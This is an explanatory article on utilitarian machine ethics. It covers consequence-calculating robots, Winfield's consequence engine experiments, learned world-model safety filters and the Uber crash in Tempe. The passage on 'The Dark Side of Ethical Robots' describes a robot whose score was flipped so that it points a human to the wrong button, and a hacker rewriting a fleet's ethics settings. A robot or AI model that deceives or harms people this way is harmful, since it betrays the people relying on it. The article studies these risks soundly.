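# Utilitarian evaluation of robot actions: calculating consequences, and the driverless car that avoids pedestrians

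## The claim that a robot which weighs consequences is ethical

Machine ethics studies how the behaviour of machines toward people could meet moral standards. One of its oldest proposals is based on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's welfare, counting each person equally. A utilitarian robot would predict the consequences of each action it could take, compare them, and choose the action that does the most good or the least harm. Driverless cars are a common example because they move among people they can injure.

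Alaieri and Vellino (2016), both of the University of Ottawa, argued that a robot which weighs consequences is ethical in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, a paper from the Eighth International Conference on Social Robotics in November 2016. For a utilitarian, they reason, the value of an action lies in the overall benefit of its consequences, so a robot that can calculate those consequences and evaluate the benefits has to count as ethical. Their example is a car that can detect pedestrians on the street and avoid them, or stop, so as not to harm them. The argument is one short paragraph long and relies on a good deal of moral theory that the paragraph does not spell out.

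### What utilitarians hold

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* reduces utilitarianism to a single principle, that we should do what produces the best consequences. It points out that nobody can apply this principle without knowing what is good, whose good counts, and whether to judge actions by their actual or foreseeable consequences.

Jeremy Bentham, who with John Stuart Mill gave the theory its classic form, thought that pleasure alone is good in itself and pain alone is bad in itself. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that the size of a pleasure or pain for one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Other utilitarians replace pleasure with the satisfaction of desires, or with a longer list of goods such as health and knowledge. "Welfare" is the neutral word for whatever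 makes a life go well. The dispute hardly matters for a car approaching a pedestrian, since a broken leg is bad on every account.

A utilitarian counts everyone affected equally, so the car's owner matters exactly as much as the stranger on the crossing. The utilitarian adds up gains and losses rather than counting the people on each side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* warns that the old slogan about the greatest happiness for the greatest number is misleading, because a few people can lose more than many people gain. Saving forty bus passengers four seconds each would not justify running over one pedestrian merely because there are more passengers. Utilitarianism also requires the best available outcome, so a car that swerves and bruises a pedestrian has done wrong if it could have stopped without making anyone worse off.

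Nobody knows for certain what the consequences of an action will be when they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Utilitarians who judge actions by their actual consequences must say that Alice acted wrongly, though she could not have known about the crash. Others judge her by what she could have expected, using expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A fatal bus crash is so improbable that it barely changes the sum, so by this standard Alice was right to buy the ticket. A robot has only predictions when it acts, so it can calculate at most expected utility. Someone judging the robot afterwards can use either standard.

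Most utilitarians do not recommend calculating consequences before every act. They offer overall utility as a criterion for whether an act is right, and leave open which decision procedure an agent should use. Similarly, physics governs the flight of a golf ball, but golfers need not work out the forces before a shot. Bentham did not expect people to run through his calculus before every moral judgement, and later utilitarians add that people who try will often get the sums wrong. On this reading, a car that stops for a pedestrian by crude reflex has done the right thing if stopping had the best consequences, and calculating them first would not have made the stop any more right.

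Utilitarians also disagree about what to evaluate. Act utilitarians judge each action by its consequences, while rule utilitarians, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, judge actions by the rules whose general adoption has the best consequences. An act-utilitarian car would work out at every crossing whether stopping does more good than driving on. A rule-utilitarian car might stop at every occupied crossing because its designers had concluded that people fare better when all cars do so. Alaieri and Vellino do not say which form they mean, but a robot that calculates the consequences of its actions as it goes is an act-utilitarian design.

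### Where ethics enters the machine

Alaieri and Vellino start from the sense-plan-act scheme, a standard way of organising robot software, and divide a robot's processing into five stages:

1. obtaining information, for instance from sensors;
2. analysing it, by sorting and combining the data;
3. generating alternative courses of action, which includes computing their outcomes;
4. selecting one of the alternatives;
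5. performing the action.

In the pedestrian case, the cameras capture an image and the software classifies a shape in it as a person. The car then lists its candidate actions (the actions a robot compares before choosing one), such as braking, steering around the person and continuing ahead, and estimates the outcome of each. It selects braking, and the brakes engage.

Ethics becomes relevant at stages three and four. Alaieri and Vellino argue that the defining feature of an ethical agent is autonomy of choice, meaning that it faces several courses of action and has a method for selecting one. Baxter, a robot used for a few specific and repetitive tasks, has some autonomy but cannot make complex decisions of this kind. At stage four, a moral theory provides the standard for judging each alternative. Alaieri and Vellino consider two such theories, utilitarianism and deontology, the view that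 duties such as not killing or not deceiving hold whatever the consequences.

Five stages are arguably too few, because neither predicting what an action will do nor judging how good or bad the result would be has its own stage. A year later, *A Decision-Making Model for Ethical (Ro)bots*, by Alaieri and Vellino, expanded the scheme to ten stages, with separate ones for predicting consequences, evaluating them and deciding. Its running example is a robot that delivers pizza. The robot discards any route that breaks the law or a code of conduct, predicts what the remaining routes would lead to, and evaluates the results. One route may pass a school or run through heavier traffic, for example, and so be more likely to cause harm. The robot then decides by weighing possible harm against benefits such as a timely delivery, which Alaieri and Vellino describe as a reputational and financial benefit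 to the company. A strict utilitarian would object that the company's revenue counts only so far as it makes somebody's life better, and even then counts no more than an equal benefit to a passer-by.

### Being able to calculate and choosing by the result

The 2016 paper contains a strong claim and a much weaker one. The strong claim is that robots able to calculate consequences and evaluate benefits "must be considered ethical", which treats the capability alone as enough to make a robot ethical. The weaker claim, a few paragraphs later, is that a robot able to look ahead, plan and evaluate the goodness of outcomes *could be designed* to apply utilitarian principles, while a robot that can only obey rules may be better suited to deontology. This claim is modest because it concerns only what an engineer might do with a capable machine.

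A robot can have every ability that the strong claim mentions and still not be ethical. A car could estimate quite accurately how much each possible action would injure a pedestrian, log the estimates, and then take whichever action gets its passenger to the airport soonest. A weapon could calculate harm in order to cause as much of it as possible.

On a charitable reading, Alaieri and Vellino assumed that the robot also chooses among actions, since selection is a stage of their model and their car does avoid people, though a car with a fixed instruction to stop for obstacles would too. But just before the strong claim, they also say that an ethical robot's actions must conform to ethical norms and result from "some process that morally obligates it" to perform them. They do not explain what such a process would be in software, and the ability to calculate consequences is not an obvious candidate.

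Suppose the robot does choose by the result. That is still not enough to make it utilitarian, as one can see from the rule for rational choice that Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, takes from the leading textbook of artificial intelligence. A rational agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, where the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*)

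The sum runs over every state of the world *s* that might result. P(*s* | *a*, *e*) is the probability that action *a* leads to *s*, given the evidence *e*, and U(*s*) is the value of that state. The formula does not specify whose welfare U measures. It could measure everyone's, but Kuipers notes that in practice it typically represents the agent's own expected reward, whereas utilitarians aim at the overall welfare of everyone in society. For example, a poker program that maximises its expected winnings follows the formula but is not utilitarian.

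Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* states the claim more cautiously. If consequences have at least some moral significance, then a robot that considers them is taking one kind of moral consideration into account. The robot's maker can say this without making the "much stronger claim" that the robot can choose the right action all things considered.

### Earlier designs

The proposal was 25 years old when Alaieri and Vellino made it. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a workshop paper by a computer scientist at Boston College, listed four things that a robot would need in order to reason from consequences: a way to describe the situation in the world, a way to generate possible actions, a means of predicting the situation each action would produce, and a method of evaluating that situation. Prediction would be extremely difficult to program, he thought, but the "ethical"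 component was the evaluation. He wrote it as a weighted sum over persons:

Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or goodness that person *i* receives, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the robot gives that person. Robots with different weights can calculate consequences equally well. Equal weights make the robot a utilitarian. A weight of 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else makes it an egoist, and higher weights for the badly off answer some of the complaints about injustice.

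Gips was less hopeful about the project than his successors. He questioned how a robot could predict pleasure or well-being in a form that one can add up, or even compare, across individuals, though he wrote that consequentialist theories look the most "scientific" at first glance. He thought a list of moral rules might be more promising.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a working program, Jeremy, as an implementation of Bentham's theory with simplified inputs. The project's website, Machine Ethics, lists the program under 2004. The user types in an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five levels from "very pleasurable" (2) to "very displeasurable" (−2) and one of three likelihoods (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds the products for everyone affected, and reports the action with the highest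 total. The user must supply every consequence because the program makes no predictions. From this work, Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as human beings, given the same data, because a program can do the arithmetic strictly and without favouritism. They still moved on to a theory with several duties, because most ethicists think Bentham's theory permits violations of individual rights.

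Jeremy's scale would work badly in a driverless car. If driving on has a small chance of hitting a pedestrian, the worst rating available is "very displeasurable" and the lowest likelihood is "not very likely", so driving on scores −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. Braking is very likely to annoy the passenger somewhat, so it scores −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. Jeremy would therefore recommend driving on. The fault lies in the scale rather than in Bentham's theory, because a death can be rated only twice as bad as an annoyance and no risk can be rated lower than one in five.

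*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposed a much wider scale. It described a household robot that would mop floors, make tea and clean the kitchen counter while maximising expected human well-being. The first version would measure well-being by vital signs, with death scoring −1000 and optimal vital signs +1000; a fever of 104°F might score −800. Two Bayesian networks (webs of variables linked by conditional probabilities) would model the user's health and the hazards of the house, such as the chance of a fall on a wet floor. A third would add the robot's possible actions and the utilities of their outcomes. A planner would then work out the best action for every state the robot might enter. For example, the robot would mop when nobody was likely to walk through before the floor dried.

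Cloos answered the complaint that no machine can compute all the consequences for all people for all time. Utilitarians use utility as the criterion of right action, so the robot can choose its actions by a more tractable procedure, and maximising expected utility is a natural one. But the first Utilibot would monitor only one person, so it would never weigh people equally or add up their utilities, which is what distinguishes utilitarianism from good nursing. A second person enters the calculations only in Utilibot 3.0, which the paper sketches in a few sentences.

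### Brake or continue

In the pedestrian case, the calculation must include at least two people. In this example, they are a car's only passenger and a pedestrian who may step into the car's path. The pedestrian's death counts as −1000, as on the Utilibot's scale. The other figures are illustrative: −1 for the passenger's delay, and a further −100 for a minor injury to the passenger if the car behind fails to stop in time.

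| Candidate action | Possible outcome | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The pedestrian steps out and dies | 0.02 | −1000 | −20 |
| Continue | Nobody comes to harm | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | Delay, and the car behind hits this one | 0.01 | −101 | −1.01 |
| Brake | Delay only | 0.99 | −1 | −0.99 |

Continuing has an expected utility of −20 and braking has one of −2, so a car that chooses the higher value will brake. This choice depends on the probabilities and on the weight given to each person. If the chance of killing the pedestrian fell below 0.002, or one in 500, the car would drive on. A car that gave its passenger a weight of 1 and the pedestrian a weight of 0 would score continuing at 0 and braking at −2, so it would not slow down.

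## How a robot can predict the results of its own actions

The table for braking and continuing listed the possible outcomes in advance. A real robot has to predict them before it acts, which it can do by simulating itself in the scene. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, calls such a simulator a consequence engine. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave one to a small wheeled robot and tested whether it could keep a second robot, standing in for a human, from falling into a hole.

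### The consequence engine

The engine works as a loop:

1. A tracking system reports the positions and headings of the robot and of everything else that moves, and the engine copies them into the simulator.
2. The simulator runs one candidate action, together with the predicted movements of everyone else.
3. The engine scores the result for danger, once for the robot and once for the human.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for every candidate action, the engine passes the scores to the robot's controller, which selects an action.

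Half a second later, the engine discards these results and starts again from updated positions. Restarting limits the effect of prediction errors, because the simulation of an encounter becomes more accurate as the robots get closer to each other.

The half-second cycle also limits how much the robot can simulate. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement per cycle. Winfield and colleagues simulated each action ten seconds ahead, long enough for the stand-in for the human to travel about 0.7 m. That left time for about 30 candidate actions. A car at 50 km/h covers 0.7 m in a twentieth of a second, so we can infer little about traffic from these figures. The robot also had outside help. The simulator ran on a laptop, overhead cameras did the tracking, and the experimenters had programmed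 the hole into the simulation beforehand.

Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) describes the engine as a governor that runs alongside the robot's controller and blocks candidate actions that have bad consequences. The controller chooses among the rest in its usual way. In a car, the navigation software might favour continuing ahead because that is the quickest way to the airport. If the simulated car then hits a pedestrian, the engine blocks that action, and the navigation software has to choose between braking and steering around the pedestrian. However, if the engine blocks every action but one, it in effect decides what the car does.

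### The hole in the ground

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole. They rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a low-speed collision scores 4. Their original table does not include the sums.

| Candidate action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |
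| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |

Under their rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot keeps to the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead right and bumps into the human, which may keep the human from reaching the hole. Adding the two columns leads to the same choice, because its sum of 8 is the lowest.

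Suppose that the rescue would destroy the robot, so that moving ahead right scores 10 for the robot and 4 for the human. The sum is then 14, against 10 for standing still, so a robot that minimised the sum would stand still and let the human fall. Winfield's rule still selects the rescue, because it considers only the human's scores whenever those scores differ. On Robohub, Winfield calls the robot's ethics consequentialist, which is right, since the predicted results alone determine the choice. But the rule does not add up the results for everyone, as a utilitarian would. It also does not calculate expected utility, because each action gets a single predicted result with no probability attached.

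A utilitarian could reply that the plain sum is a poor version of the theory. A robot presumably has no welfare, so its destruction matters only as a loss to the people who own or need it. If danger to the robot counts for a fraction *w* of the same danger to a human, the rescue has a danger score of 10*w* + 4 and standing still has a score of 10. The rescue therefore has the lower score whenever *w* is below 0.6, which it surely is.

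The two approaches still lead to different choices over small harms. Suppose one action has a danger score of 10 for the robot and 3 for the human, and another has a score of 0 for the robot and 4 for the human. Winfield's rule chooses the first, wrecking the robot to spare the human one point of danger, whereas the weighted sum does so only if *w* is below 0.1. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, admit the same flaw in their own version of the engine, which cannot allow a robot to come "too close" to a human even when that would save the robot from destruction.

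### One human to save, then two

The laboratory robot's engine compared destinations on a grid around the hole and the goal, rather than using the table or the two-branch rule directly. It scored each destination by adding two functions. One rewarded progress toward the goal. The other, which was stronger and applied only when the simulation showed somebody in danger, rewarded moving toward that person. Dennis and colleagues point out that a weighted sum like this can reproduce a strict priority for humans if the weights are right, and Winfield's team had chosen the weights to do so.

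The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 m and contained a virtual hole 60 cm square. The stand-in could not sense the hole and drove straight at it, but it used infrared sensors to veer away from anything in its path, so the rescuer could save it by getting in its way. When the rescuer was alone in the arena, it steered around the hole in every run. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the rescuer left its route, deflected the stand-in and went on to its goal, again in every run. Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs these two trials included.

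They then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that in 33 runs the rescuer saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times. The rescuer clearly had time to save one, but in the failed runs it dithered, in Winfield's term, starting toward one stand-in, turning toward the other almost at once, and losing the seconds it needed.

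This happened because the engine started afresh every half-second and kept no record of which rescue was already under way. When the two stand-ins were in nearly equal danger, a small change in position could reverse the choice. The successes depended a good deal on luck. No two runs began at exactly the same moment or place, and sometimes the engine detected danger to one stand-in slightly earlier than danger to the other, which gave the rescuer a head start.

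Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking the tie because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. For a utilitarian, it does not matter which of the two the robot saves, but saving one is better than saving neither, so tossing a coin and sticking to the result would have been an improvement in those 14 runs. In their workshop slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) consider making the robot stick to its first decision and call this "just as bad". A robot that never revised its choice might keep chasing someone who had already turned away from the hole. But the verdict seems too harsh when both people are about to fall.

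Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the engine to a NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 cm tall, with a second NAO as the human. Their "ethical layer" can impose an action as well as block one, but it imposes the best action only if that action scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This stops the robot from switching back and forth over meaningless differences. The layer could fail in a new way with two humans in danger, which they did not test. Two equally good rescues would score within 0.2 of each other, so the layer might impose neither.

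The NAO's scoring rule also makes the priority for humans less than absolute. The layer rates the human's safety from 0 to 1, based on how far from a dangerous spot the human is likely to end up. At 0.75 or below, only that rating counts. Above 0.75, the layer considers the robot's own safety and whether it is obeying an order, so a trivial risk to the human doesn't override everything else. Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments to check the resulting order of priorities. The robot avoided the dangerous spot when nothing else was at stake, walked to it when the human ordered it to, approached it to stop the human from getting there, and put off obeying an order until it had stopped the human.

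### The crowded corridor

The rescue experiments show that a consequence engine can work, but not how much better it is than simple reflexes. Blum, Winfield and Hafner made that comparison in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018). A robot had to travel the length of a corridor 1 m wide while five others moved around in it at random, like people looking at their phones. In the baseline runs, the robot headed straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle a few centimetres away. In the other runs, it used a consequence engine. Each pair of runs began from the same positions, and the team repeated the comparison 54 times with real robots and 88 times in pure simulation.

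With real robots, another robot was within 22 cm of the robot 25.2% of the time without the engine and 2.0% of the time with it. In simulation, the engine cut this share from 22.3% to 0.3%. However, it also lengthened the average real run from 19.6 to 31.6 seconds, and the distance the robot covered from 1.93 to 2.65 m.

The scoring determined in advance how much delay was acceptable. Each destination earned points for progress, but if the simulation predicted that another robot would come within 22 cm, the engine typically subtracted a hundred times the highest available score. In principle, a large enough benefit could outweigh a penalty of this kind, but this one was so large that it worked as a constraint, which no saving of time could override. A utilitarian would want to know how bad it is to pass someone at 21 cm before ruling it out regardless of the benefit.

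The results also look better than they would with real pedestrians, who can't be modelled as accurately. The simulator ran the same control software as the five other robots, which stood in for people, so the engine had an almost perfect model of their behaviour. The engine also assumed that the other robots were not predicting anything themselves. According to Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment*, when two robots with engines meet head-on, they sometimes keep moving aside into each other's way, like two people on a pavement.

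### Proving what the engine will choose

Experiments cover only the situations that somebody thought to stage. Dennis and colleagues therefore tried model checking, in which a program checks whether a given statement holds in every possible execution of a piece of software. This requires a finite number of situations, so they rewrote the engine and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the middle, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving toward it at each step.

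Proofs showed that the robot always reaches its goal, and that a human in danger never falls if the robot has a safe path to them. Humans can still fall when the hole lies between them and the robot and there is no safe way across. One of the two humans fell in about 72% of cases, because the robot's first move always took it to the far corner, as close to its goal as it could safely get, which left the hole between it and that human. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot predict that a harmless move now will make a rescue impossible later.

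Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, assigned each one every possible combination of four bad outcomes (a fall or a collision, for the human or the robot), and examined every choice the engine could make. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. The proof covers how the engine selects actions, but not whether its predictions are accurate. If the simulator wrongly shows the human walking past the hole, the human will fall even though the engine followed its priorities correctly.

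The rewritten engine is closer to utilitarianism than the two-branch rule was, because it adds up danger scores. It totals the scores for humans and robots separately and prefers the action with the lowest human total, using the robot total only to break ties. It therefore prefers two humans in minor collisions (4 + 4 = 8) to one human in the hole (10).

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, extended the design with a planner that generates protective actions, because a governor that only vetoes other software's proposals cannot rescue anyone when no rescue is proposed. They also added a recorder that logs the reasoning for later inspection, and they verified that the decision module obeys Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they chose as a familiar example and not as a serious moral code. They acknowledge that in an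 unpredictable world nobody can prove that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts "for the right reasons".

### The same engine with a different score

The engine's scores do not have to favour people. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two NAO robots in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The arena had two buttons, one correct and one incorrect. The robot with the engine knew which button was correct, while the other, playing the human, had to guess. The engine compared five candidate actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, and pointing at either button. For each action, it predicted where both players would end up and calculated a desirability for the human, *q*ₕ, and another for the robot, *q*ₑ, each of which rose with that player's distance from the incorrect button.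 A single line of code then turned the two values into a score.

| Version | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | Points out the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | *q*ₑ | Goes to the correct button itself, whatever the human does |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | Points out the wrong button if the human is heading for the correct one |

Vanderelst and Winfield show three repetitions of each case. More would add little because, as they acknowledge, the result follows from the design. In terms of Gips's weighted sum, the ethical version gives the human a weight of 1 and the robot 0, the competitive version reverses these weights, and the aggressive version gives the human −1. The aggressive version depends on a good model of the human, because it works only if the human tends to follow its advice. It is a working counterexample to Alaieri and Vellino's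 strong claim.

In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still recommended building ethical robots, provided that legislation kept unscrupulous makers in check. In the version of their paper published in 2018, they doubted that it was wise to put ethical decision making into driverless cars at all. Their worst case is a hacker who changes the ethics settings of a whole fleet. Hackers can attack ordinary cars too, but they argue that turning those into weapons takes far more work, because an explicitly ethical car concentrates its behaviour in a few rules that an attacker can rewrite. This argument is weaker against having such rules than against leaving them exposed or adjustable, since any car that can avoid pedestrians must already be able to locate them.

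### Robots that learn to predict

Programmers wrote the simulators in all these robots by hand. They specified the hole, the walls and the other robots' behaviour, and the simulators could not predict anything the programmers left out. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the hand-written simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes change. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state. A predictor then estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action.

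Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video for *V-JEPA 2*, a project at Meta. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. Using the resulting model, arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects when shown an image of the goal, although the team had collected no data from those robots and had not trained the model for those tasks.

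Such a robot still chooses by comparing predicted results. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) describes a common method. The planner draws many random sequences of actions and predicts the latent state each would lead to. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's latent state, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats the process. The robot carries out the first part of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again, much as Winfield's engine started afresh every half-second.

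The score, however, is now a distance from a goal, and it has no separate term for effects on the human. An arm that knocks somebody's hand aside on the way to the cup scores as well as one that waits, unless the difference shows in the final latent state. The distance can be a poor guide even to the task. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that it can omit relevant details. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, observe that a planner that optimises this distance alone may favour actions whose predicted end state, once decoded, does not match the goal. Their planner also checks the decoded state and searches differently, and it raised the average success rate in four control domains from 77.5% to 94.8%.

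Some planners learn the evaluation too. The TD-MPC planner in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) trains one network to predict the next state and another to predict the reward for each action. People can't read a robot's priorities from a trained network the way Dennis and colleagues could read them from a short list.

Other robots use a world model in training but not when they act. *ActField* (2026) contrasts TD-MPC, which searches for actions when it has to act, with Dreamer, which uses imagined sequences during training to learn a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions. A car with such a policy could brake for a pedestrian without comparing braking with other actions, because any weighing of consequences would have happened in training. This car would not fit Alaieri and Vellino's five stages, even if it injured fewer people.

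The modern method closest to Winfield's governor is the latent safety filter. As *AnySafe* (2025) explains, this filter combines a learned estimate of how close the robot is to an unavoidable failure with a policy that steers it away. AnySafe lets the user specify what counts as failure with an image while the robot is running, so a designer no longer has to foresee every hazard. The classical mathematical guarantees for safety filters assume that the engineer knows how the system moves, but *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that a learned world model breaks this assumption, because its errors spread into the safety estimate. The paper proposes continually comparing the model's predictions with what the robot then observes. The worse the recent predictions were, the wider the range of possible states the filter accounts for, and its safety estimate is based on the worst state in that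 range.

Making a safety filter more cautious does not help if the latent state omits the danger. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter can distinguish situations only by the information the encoder keeps, so it makes the same decision for a safe and an unsafe situation that share a latent state. If an encoder gave an empty street and a street with a half-hidden pedestrian the same latent state, no scoring rule could make the car brake only for the pedestrian.

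## Detecting a pedestrian and predicting their path

The table for braking and continuing gave the pedestrian a 2% chance of stepping out and dying. A real car has to estimate that figure from its own sensors, often in only a second or two. Any error in the estimate affects the expected utilities, and the calculation leaves out any danger the car hasn't detected.

### From sensor readings to a collision probability

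*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually detailed public account of how a car detects a pedestrian and predicts their path. It is the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The lidar had a range of just over 100 m, which a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) covers in five seconds.

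The software combined the readings from all three kinds of sensor to detect objects, and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It tracked each object to work out its speed and heading. It then generated several possible paths for the object from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

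To calculate expected utility, a car also needs to know how likely each path is. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or cross, quickly or slowly, so the forecast should be a probability distribution over positions at each future time. The car compares this distribution with its own trajectory, meaning its planned path together with the speed at each point on it. The probability that car and pedestrian are in contact at time *t* is

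P(contact at *t*) = ∫ *p*ₜ(*x*) d*x*, taken over *C*(*t*)

Here *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability density of the pedestrian being at position *x* at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the area the car will cover at that time, plus a margin for the width of a person. Adding up the results for successive moments would count the same collision many times. A simple way to avoid this is to draw a few thousand random paths from the forecast and calculate the share that run into the car.

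Suppose a car is two seconds away from a pedestrian who has a 3% chance of stepping out now. Pedestrians who step out walk at 1.4 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35 m/s. When the car arrives, they will have walked about 2.8 m on average, and the car will occupy the strip between 0.7 and 3.1 m from the kerb. If walking speeds follow a normal distribution, and we ignore the length of the car, 66% of those who step out will be in the strip. The collision probability is 0.03 × 0.66, or about 0.02, which matches the braking table if every collision is fatal.

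If the car slows enough to arrive a second later, most people who stepped out will already have crossed its path. Only about 15% will still be in the strip, and the collision probability falls to about 0.004. Each candidate action therefore has its own collision probability.

### How sure must a car be before it brakes?

So far the example has assumed that there is a pedestrian. Often the car's sensors detect only a dark shape that might be a person, a bin or a shadow, and the car must decide whether to brake before it can tell which.

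Let *p* be the probability that the shape is a pedestrian whom the car will hit unless it brakes. Let *M* be the cost of missing a pedestrian and *F* the cost of a false alarm, that is, of braking for nothing. Continuing has an expected cost of *pM*, and braking has one of (1 − *p*)*F*. Braking is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *M* is 10,000 times *F*, the threshold is 1 in 10,001. A car that brakes at exactly this threshold will make 10,000 needless stops for each pedestrian it saves, and those stops together do as much harm as hitting the pedestrian would have. The car in the braking table, with its threshold of 1 in 500, is less cautious.

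Setting the threshold involves a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical detail of the vision software. For any threshold *p*, we can calculate the ratio of harms that would justify it, *M*/*F* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *M* is the harm of a pedestrian's death and *F* is the harm of a needless stop. An engineer who makes the car ignore every shape with less than a 50% chance of being a person in effect treats the death as no worse than the stop. A threshold of 1% implies that the death is 99 times worse. The engineer may never have thought about it this way, and may have chosen the number because the car drove smoothly in tests.

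The formula simplifies the choice. It treats the detector's score as a true probability, which is correct only if about one in a hundred of the shapes that score 1% are people. It also leaves out gentler options. Easing off the accelerator has much milder consequences than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at a lower probability. The car can also wait for the next camera image, which adds almost no risk when the shape is 80 m away but could be fatal at 15 m.

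Needless braking can also injure people, because it throws passengers against their seat belts and the car behind may not stop in time. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though some of these may not have involved needless braking. False alarms can add up quickly, because most of the time a car has nobody in front of it. Boigon (2024), in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say*, reported carmakers' objection that a US rule on automatic braking would produce more false stops. A utilitarian has to take that objection seriously, since *F* includes injuries as well as annoyance.

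### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's car was travelling at about 45 mph along a street in Tempe with a human operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, away from any crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table gives the classifications and predicted paths that NTSB investigators recovered from the car's data.

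| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
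| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. The woman was moving steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

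Uber's software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path, because the designers had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The omission was strange because the fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing between junctions, and operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered them.

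For the first 4.4 seconds, the consequence calculation failed at the prediction step. The sensors had found an object, but the system did not predict that it would be in the car's path, so continuing ahead appeared harmless. A better moral theory would not have helped, because multiplying even a very high *M* by a collision probability near zero gives an expected harm near zero.

A different problem arose 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software predicted a collision that the car could avoid only by braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g). In such emergencies, the system was designed to suppress braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 m during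 that second and warned the operator only after the delay ended.

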